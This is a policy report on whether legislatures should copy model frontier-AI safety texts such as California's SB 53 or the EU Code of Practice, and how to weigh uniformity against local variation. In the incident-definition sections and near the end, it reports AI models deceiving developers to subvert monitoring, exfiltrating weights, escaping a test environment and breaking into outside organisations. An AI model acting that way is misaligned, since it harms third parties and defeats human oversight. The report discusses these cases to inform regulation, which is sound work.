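# Adopting Model Frontier-AI Safety Standards: In Full, in Part or Not at All

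## Model standards for frontier AI and the choices a jurisdiction has

A model standard is a text that several jurisdictions use as the pattern for their own rules. American building codes and commercial law have long spread this way, and since 2025 so have safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. (In the term "frontier model", "model" means a trained AI system.) A legislature that wants such rules can copy an existing text in full, take parts of it, amend it, or write its own.

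Illinois lawmakers made that choice in the spring of 2026, when they had two recent state laws to draw on. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) had taken effect on January 1, and New York's governor had signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. Congress had passed nothing comparable. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the legislators modeled their bill, SB 315, on the two laws, hoping to further a national standard that they found lacking at the federal level. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers the bill targeted, supported it. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

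The legislators added annual independent audits of the largest developers to the provisions they copied. Neither earlier law requires such audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in committee that private auditors would have to make subjective safety judgments without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, and the legislators kept the requirement.

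Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but roughly 40% of its AI market, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Because frontier developers will operate in all three states anyway, a law firm's analysis, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), calls the "substantially harmonized" statutes a de facto national compliance standard.

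### Whom the laws regulate, and why

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

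An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the threshold counts total operations rather than operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 20,000 of those chips would take about two months. Only an organisation with a very large computing budget can cross the threshold, and it is unlikely to do so by accident.

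The main appeal of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell from its training plan whether the law will apply, before anyone knows what the finished system can do. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer therefore includes anyone who "initiates the training" of a model above the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but nobody could apply it until someone had trained and tested the model.

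Computing power is a weak basis for a threshold because it measures effort and only loosely tracks danger. A more efficiently trained system below the threshold could do the same harm, and a system above it might be harmless. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frontier-AI texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the EU sets a lower threshold than the American bills do. It also reports that the EU can address the first problem by directly designating smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

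The American states, by contrast, added a second threshold, based on revenue. In Illinois, a company that meets the compute threshold is a frontier developer, and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes a death or an injury. Only large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework (the document in which a developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk) and pay for the yearly audit.

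The definition of catastrophic risk partly explains why the duties fall on the developer, even though someone else will usually be the one misusing the system. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Suing afterwards is a poor remedy for harm on that scale, and the people who can prevent it are mostly those who test the model, guard its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and decide on its release. Some of the danger also arises before any outsider has access, so the Illinois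 Act requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risk from their own internal use.

Events have made legislators take these scenarios more seriously. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS credits that episode with a marked rise in White House concern about frontier safety. Legislators have also considered regulating companies other than developers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have put obligations on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

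### Kinds of model standard

The texts that a legislature might copy differ in who wrote them and in how closely the writers hoped others would follow.

The Uniform Law Commission, which has drafted state legislation since 1892, writes the most formal kind of model standards. Its more than 300 members are lawyers, judges and law professors appointed by the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Its work includes the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and payments across the country. The commission's *What is a Uniform Act?* defines a uniform act as one that seeks to establish the same law on a subject in every jurisdiction. The commission uses the label only when it has substantial reason to expect many jurisdictions to enact the law and when uniformity is a principal objective.

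Capitol Weekly's *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting* quotes the commission's definition of a model act, under which uniformity is desirable but secondary, and the act can substantially achieve its purposes even if some states do not enact all of it. Legislatures usually treat a model act as a starting point, whereas the commission urges them to enact a uniform act exactly as written.

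Both labels reflect what the drafters hoped for, but a legislature can still enact the text unchanged, enact it with changes, or ignore it. In Pennsylvania, for instance, a bill to enact the Uniform Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act will probably have to depart from the uniform text to satisfy a Philadelphia legal aid organisation, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

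A model code is a long, technical set of rules that a specialist organisation revises in successive editions. Building codes are a familiar example. A city or state adopts one edition as law, often with amendments for local conditions.

Technical standards are narrower still. A standard-setting body, whether public, private or mixed, specifies how to do something, such as run a risk-management process, and the specification has no legal force until a law refers to it. *Governing AI*, a UNESCO brief for legislators (Gutiérrez, 2026), gives the EU's AI Act as an example. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that complies with the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The United Kingdom's AI Standards Hub has identified nearly 500 standards relevant to AI, but most of the subjects Gutiérrez lists from its catalogue,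 such as procurement, privacy and data quality, are not closely related to catastrophic risk.

A code of practice falls between a statute and a technical standard. It sets out how companies can meet duties that the statute states in general terms. The relevant one here is the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. Its safety and security chapter covers what the American state laws cover, and more.

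Another possible model is the first mover's statute, which is what Illinois used. SB 53 became a model standard because it was early and had passed. California wrote it to fit its own law and agencies, not for other jurisdictions to copy, and no committee explains its wording to other legislatures or keeps later copies consistent.

Private groups also write bills for legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, has published one that would designate frontier models as products under state product liability law and their developers as manufacturers. The bill refers to "this State" throughout so that any US state can enact it. Anthropic has offered a transparency framework for use at the federal, state or international level. Legislators should bear in mind that both organisations have a position on the subject and that Anthropic would have to comply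 with any resulting law.

### No official text exists for everyone to adopt

No official body has written a model text on frontier AI for all jurisdictions, and as of summer 2026 none seemed close to doing so.

In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission would be the natural author, and its procedure helps to explain the gap. A study committee first reviews an area of law and recommends whether to proceed. If the project goes ahead, a drafting committee of commissioners works through the year with advisers and observers. The full commission then debates the draft at its annual meeting. At least twenty states must vote in favour for the draft to be approved, according to *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). The commissioners then try to get their own legislatures to pass the act.

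The Uniform Law Commission has not taken up frontier AI. The committees it announced in February 2026 deal with matters such as deed fraud, the custody of pets after divorce and shops that refuse cash. At the July meeting the commissioners approved four acts, on trusts and estates, Indian child welfare, occupational licences for military families, and transfers to minors. They debated three more without a final vote, and none of the seven concerns AI safety. In April 2026 the commission's *Study Committees* page listed one group with artificial intelligence in its title, but that group is studying how state governments use AI. Its charge, as reproduced by the trade association CDIA, covers procurement, audits of the tools that agencies buy, bias, and appeals.

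The commission announced that committee in September 2023 and still had it at the study stage two and a half years later. The governors of California, New York and Illinois all signed frontier-AI laws within a little over nine months. Even if the commission took up frontier AI now, a finished act would probably be years away, and the states' own texts would have a long head start.

Other official and semi-official projects are related to model frontier-AI safety standards but don't provide them. The American Law Institute, a private body of jurists whose work American courts often follow, held an advisers' meeting in June 2026 on its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which concern who pays after harm. The parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, has adopted a model law on AI technologies for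 its members' parliaments. UIIP NAS of Belarus, the institute that drafted it, announced the adoption in *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025). It is an official model law, but it is for one region and, judging by its title, covers AI in general. Officials of the Commonwealth, the association of 56 mostly former British territories, are also working on model AI laws, according to Islands Business' *Commonwealth creates model laws for global AI regulation*. ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights, a network of Southeast Asian legislators, has published model legislation targeting mass surveillance, deepfakes and election interference in *AI & Human Rights* (2026). The UNESCO brief offers nine regulatory approaches to choose from but no statutory text to enact.

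### The options

A legislature with one of these texts on the table has five courses open to it, apart from doing nothing.

- Adopt the text in full, as a state does when it enacts a uniform act exactly as the commissioners wrote it.
- Adopt part of it. California's legislature did this with its own failed bill: SB 53 keeps the idea of a published safety framework from SB 1047 and leaves out the duty to be able to shut a model down.
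- Adopt it with amendments, as Illinois did when it took the scheme of the two earlier laws and inserted annual audits.
- Draft bespoke rules. Didech also introduced a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would put frontier developers and large chatbot providers under a single duty to publish a safety and child protection plan.
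- Accept compliance with another regime. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant to the extent that it follows federal rules which a state agency has designated as equivalent.

These options overlap more than a list suggests. Didech's chatbot bill has its own structure and subject, yet it says a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan, and SB 315 uses the same words. Drafters who write a new bill still tend to work from someone else's statute. They can also borrow from other approaches. Gutiérrez lists supervised testing schemes, liability rules and amendments to existing sector laws among those that legislators can combine.

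A legislature chooses among these options for each provision, and SB 315 uses nearly all of them. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same casualty and damage figures, and covers the same kinds of incident, as California's law as described by Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) in *Zooming In On AI*. For the term "artificial intelligence", however, the bill refers to the definition in Illinois's existing Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. The audit section is an addition, and the section on federal rules accepts an outside regime. The section that bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models invokes a specific home-rule clause of the Illinois Constitution, so no other state could use its wording.

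This sorting is partly political and partly ordinary drafting work. Capitol Weekly lists questions to ask before copying any outside act, including whether its terms fit the state's existing definitions, whether it conflicts with existing law, and how courts elsewhere have read it. The Illinois drafters could answer the first two by searching their own state's statutes. They had little information on the third because SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when their bill passed.

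## Choosing the text to start from

The Illinois legislators started from California's statute, SB 53, and other American legislatures will probably do the same. Governor Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Before choosing it, legislators should know what it requires and what the other available texts would require instead.

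### SB 53, duty by duty

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full statute. The main duty falls on large frontier developers. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice
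2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
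9. setting up internal governance to make sure all of this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

The word "approaches" limits the duty. A developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment, for example, but that approach can be to use none. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Once a developer has published its framework, however, failing to follow it breaks the law. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

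Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report contains mostly basic information: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that already puts this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release, does not need to write a separate report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

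A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. Only one category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

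A model that broke into another company's database without hurting anyone could therefore fall outside the reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that models have since gained unauthorised access to external databases. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. A legislature copying the definition should probably widen it.

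Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Both these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see only an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027.

The whistleblower provisions forbid a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They are strong for the people they cover. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to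 the person who used it. But the provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law has much less protection.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no penalty under it. Anyone copying the section should check that they want this limit.

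The law has applied only since January 1, 2026, so there is little experience with it. An early guide for company lawyers, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. Outsiders also disagree about whom the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight companies. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counts only three models above the compute threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI.

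### The EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is much more demanding than SB 53. It contains ten commitments and specifies much of the process that SB 53 requires a company to describe. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, which took nine months and included several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

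Before placing a model on the market, a signatory identifies the systemic risks (the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models), builds scenarios for each, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

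If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 contains no such rule.

The signatory company sends a report of its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must include the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. The chapter also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, independent evaluators get free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and the company ordinarily cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

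The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if no one is injured.

SB 53 goes further on public disclosure, though, because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions. The EU chapter requires only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, although the AI Office gets the unredacted framework.

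The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Act's duties are compulsory, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only this chapter.

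In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs called their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. They also acknowledged how much it depends on other measures. They wanted an AI Office safety unit expanded to 100 people, a whistleblower channel that EU law did not yet provide, and a regular procedure for updating the text. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the AI Act's compute threshold might catch hundreds of models within a few years.

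A country that copied the chapter would not have the AI Office to apply it. Many of the measures require whatever is "appropriate" or "state of the art". That wording lets the duties become stricter as the science improves, without an amendment. But someone in government has to know what the state of the art is and be able to argue about it with a developer's staff. A small regulator may get more from SB 53's public documents, because researchers and journalists can help review them.

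### Promises, private drafts and technical standards

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the first 16 signatories, and others joined later. The British and South Korean governments announced the text, but CSIS thinks the wording was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

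The commitments have no legal force, yet they contain a stronger promise than SB 53 does. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promises to set and publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. No authority can hold the company to those thresholds. CSIS observes that Anthropic acted consistently with the commitments when it restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, but another company might have decided differently. CSIS also reports that a group called Project Midas, which graded the signatories' performance, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

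Anthropic's 2025 transparency framework is a company's proposal for legislation. It would apply only to the largest developers and systems, and would require those developers to assess and mitigate risks and disclose their safety practices. It would also protect whistleblowers. CSIS groups it with the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the texts it examined. The framework was the only one without security measures to protect the model and its weights, which CSIS found surprising. California has since tested many of the same ideas in a statute.

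The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would let an injured person sue the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer of a defective product. The court would consider whether people could realistically have intervened to stop the model, whether the company had reasonable safety and security protocols, and how well it had tested the model before release. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Contracts that shift the developer's liability to its customers would be void. If a developer failed to keep its test records for six years, the court could assume they contained evidence against it.

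The bill's compute figure is in brackets so that a state can adjust it, but the scope needs more attention. The bill defines a frontier model by what it could do without meaningful human control, and the ability to cause one death or severe psychological harm is enough. That covers far more than SB 53 does, and a developer could not be sure from its training plan whether the law would apply. Under the bill, complying with regulations does not by itself defeat liability. A state could enact the bill alongside a disclosure law but not in place of one, because it does not require anyone to publish or report anything before harm occurs.

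Technical standards have been in use for longer but cover less of the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk. Neither is specific to frontier models or contains a rule for when to withhold one. The European standards bodies have been working mainly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These standards suit a supporting role, and both main texts already give them one. SB 53 makes standards the first topic of the framework, and the EU chapter lets signatories rely on international standards as far as they cover its provisions.

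### What the texts share

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills (the three that became law, California's vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts), the EU chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's framework. It found that in all nine, the developer adopts a safety framework, publishes it in some form, and assesses and mitigates its models' risks. Nearly all also require security measures, and most protect whistleblowers.

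This agreement is somewhat superficial. CSIS counts risk mitigation as common to SB 53 and the EU chapter, but California requires a developer to describe its mitigations and carry them out, whereas an EU signatory has to keep mitigating until the risk is acceptable. This is the most important difference between the two, and a legislator who reads only the list of four measures would miss it.

The texts differ in their stated scope. The heaviest EU duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, three models are above 10^26, and the EU threshold covers about fifteen more. Most of the American bills cover the same kinds of incident as the Illinois Act, while the EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. A single death can count as a serious incident in the EU, whereas the casualty figures in the American definitions of catastrophic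 risk are far higher.

Agreement among the nine texts is weaker evidence that the four measures are right than it would be if nine groups had reached it separately. CSIS traces the convergence to the same people and organisations working on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups for the EU chapter. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for another part of the Code and a co-author of the policy report behind SB 53. Many of the same companies and advocacy groups lobbied or commented on both sides of the Atlantic. People from the Global South were conspicuously absent, so a government there has particular reason to check whether the four measures fit its problems.

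### Who wrote it, and who changed it

SB 53 also had many contributors. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, and several technology and business associations opposed it or demanded changes.

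The September 2025 committee analysis lists the concessions legislators then made to the opposition. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

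None of these cuts is necessarily a mistake. Some legislators may have thought $10 million excessive, and a narrower bill is easier to pass. But the cuts came out of a bargain among Californian interests in one month of 2025, and a legislature elsewhere that copies the final text adopts the same compromises. Illinois legislators evidently noticed this, since they required audits.

Tracing a text's history like this takes staff time. Part-time legislatures, which may gain the most from a ready-made text, have the fewest staff to find out what its authors wanted.

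### Is SB 53 strong enough to copy?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework", citing four omissions.

The law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so the Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. It also sets no minimum for what the commitments must contain, so a company could publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it does not consider the risk important. No agency can update the law's coverage without new legislation. If a company discovers a serious danger in a model already in use, the law neither requires it to act nor gives the government emergency powers.

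The statute does have all these omissions, but they do not matter equally to every adopter. The complaint about updating applies mainly to Congress, which can take years to amend a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that active state legislatures, including California's, can probably make changes as needed. The lack of any minimum standard is more serious. Publishing an empty framework would do some harm to a company's reputation, but companies' record of managing risk voluntarily is not reassuring. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

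Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles and similarly found it "foundational but limited", with only partial or vague alignment. The principles come from a particular governance framework, so the result depends on accepting that framework. CSIS is friendlier to the state laws but still describes the most widely accepted measures as the minimum common denominator. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a lock-in effect, with the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moving toward disclosure once California had settled on it.

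Defenders of SB 53 mostly accept that it is modest and argue that modesty is right for now. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Ziosi and colleagues add that governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. In their view, requiring companies to disclose their practices and report incidents gives legislators evidence on which to base the next law.

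The Carnegie group knows the subject well and also has a stake in it. Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, was one of the authors and has since joined Anthropic. Another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The group writes that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

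So the two camps disagree less about what SB 53 lacks than about whether to wait for it. The transparency argument depends on the disclosures being informative and on legislators acting on them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope but warns that the quarterly summaries will become a formality unless the state analyses and shares what it learns. California's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 2027, so little evidence from the law is available yet.

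The argument also gets weaker with each state that copies the law. Once California has forced a developer to publish its framework, anyone can read it, so an identical duty in a second state produces no new public document. The second state does gain its own confidential reports and enforcement power. To learn something California has not, it needs to add a provision. Verification is the obvious candidate, because SB 53 relies mostly on trusting developers and includes only a little verification. The California report itself warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent checks on what companies claim.

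### Questions to ask of any candidate text

- Does each provision make the developer do something, or only describe what it does? Going through the verbs takes an afternoon and is probably the quickest way to tell a strong text from a weak one.
- What must a developer do when it finds that a risk is too high, and who can overrule its judgment?
- Who will read the reports? If the answer is two people in an emergency-management office, a text built on detailed technical submissions will not work as intended.
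- What did earlier drafts contain, who asked for the changes, and do those reasons apply here?
- Can someone outside the company work out whether the law covers it?
- Has anyone used the text yet? Signatures and endorsements are weaker evidence than filed reports, completed audits or a contested penalty.
- What other law does it rely on? The EU chapter assumes the AI Act, the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 assume the rest of California's Labor Code, and the liability bill assumes a state's existing product liability law. Without those, the same words may mean something else or nothing at all.

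## Weighing a common text against local rules

A legislature that has found a good text still has to decide how closely to follow it. Changing the text may make the law work better at home, but it also makes the law less like the law elsewhere. Economists and lawyers have argued about this trade-off for decades, mostly over commercial law and product regulation. Some of their arguments apply well to frontier AI, while others hardly apply.

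### What a common text saves

The usual argument for uniformity is that it lowers compliance costs. A company subject to several laws has to learn each of them and may have to run parallel procedures. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) adds the cost of finding out which state's law applies, since the parties to a sale may not know until a court decides.

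Frontier developers have to follow all three state laws. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's alert, says the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. How much extra work this creates depends on how the laws differ. California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and Illinois allows 72 hours, so a company can satisfy both by always reporting within 72 hours. Differences in wording are harder to handle. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while Illinois's runs from the moment the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so someone has to decide, for each event, whether both periods have started. The alert recommends a single compliance programme for all three states,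 which suggests that their laws rarely contradict each other.

A common text also makes incident reports comparable across states. If one state counts every theft of model weights as an incident and another counts only thefts that lead to injury, nobody can add up their totals or tell which developer has the better record. This matters more for frontier AI than for, say, car accidents, because few companies will report and each state will have very few incidents to learn from.

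States that use the same words can also use each other's court decisions. Kobayashi and Ribstein give the example of a proposed uniform act under which software could be "merchantable", meaning good enough for ordinary sale, even with some bugs. Rulings on how many bugs were too many would have been little help in a state whose statute did not use that test. Courts will likewise have to interpret phrases like "materially increased catastrophic risk". They will probably get few chances, because private parties cannot sue for non-compliance with California's law (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), and New York and Illinois have the same limit. Having so few rulings makes each one more valuable to the other states.

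Finally, a common text leaves companies less room to play jurisdictions off against each other. The threat to relocate is weak, because a developer that moves its headquarters out of Illinois is still subject to the Illinois Act as long as it has users there. Lobbyists can more easily point out that California does not require what the legislature is considering. A common text removes that argument if it already contains the provision in question, but strengthens it if it does not.

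### What local variation can add

The economist Wallace Oates made the classic case for local decisions. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) describes decentralisation as "a way to adapt public outputs to local tastes and circumstances". Under his 1972 decentralisation theorem, letting each place choose its own level of a public good is better than giving every place the same level if certain conditions hold. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) lists four: people want different things, people with similar wants live near each other, the effects do not spill over borders, and there are no economies of scale.

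A town park roughly meets these conditions, but protection against AI catastrophes does not. If a developer guards its model weights better because of a law in Illinois, people in Ohio are safer too. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs the same whether one state relies on the results or fifty do. Californians and Illinoisans also probably have similar preferences about preventing incidents that kill more than 50 people. So the theorem gives little support to differing state rules on catastrophic risk. It does not show that a uniform rule would be better, either, because that depends on which rule the states would end up with, and the theorem does not predict this. Local circumstances are a better reason for rules to vary than local preferences. States have different agencies, courts and existing statutes, and some have nobody who could read a technical risk assessment.

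The differences between countries are larger. Sykes (1999), in *The (Limited) Role of Regulatory Harmonization in International Goods and Services Markets*, argues that making regulations identical is usually worse than tolerating differences within legal limits, with mutual recognition where appropriate (each country accepts products that meet the other's rules). According to a summary by Princeton University (2021), he reasons that countries differ in income, culture, taste and willingness to take risks, which generally justifies different rules even though companies must pay to satisfy them all. Sykes makes an exception for technical compatibility between products. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is probably the format of incident reports, where hardly anyone benefits from a local version.

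Mutual recognition works less well when the danger crosses borders along with the product. For such cases, Sykes (2000) concludes in *Regulatory Competition or Regulatory Harmonization* that governments almost always need considerable cooperation and should almost always keep some variety in their rules. That is sensible, but legislators still have to work out which provisions need cooperation and which should vary.

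Differences in local rules also let states test policies. In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition matters when people quote Brandeis on AI policy. If Oklahoma's ice policy was a mistake, mainly Oklahomans paid too much for ice. With frontier AI, one state's experiment may also harm other states, whether or not they agreed to it.

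States also share the results of their experiments, which is why legislatures probably experiment too little. Kobayashi and Ribstein observe that a legislator who develops a new law has no property right in it. Other states can copy the law if it succeeds, and the legislator gets the blame if it fails.

Local experiments are especially useful for correcting mistakes in a common text. In May 2026 Illinois legislators kept California's rule that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. That summer OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said in July that its models had infiltrated three outside organisations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring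 for such conduct during training and evaluation. If Illinois had written a broader definition, California could now copy it.

### A rule for deciding

A legislature should depart from the common text if the local gain, plus the value of what other jurisdictions learn from the change, exceeds the added compliance cost plus the value of the comparability lost. It should apply this test to each provision separately, since a good reason to change the audit section doesn't justify changing the definitions.

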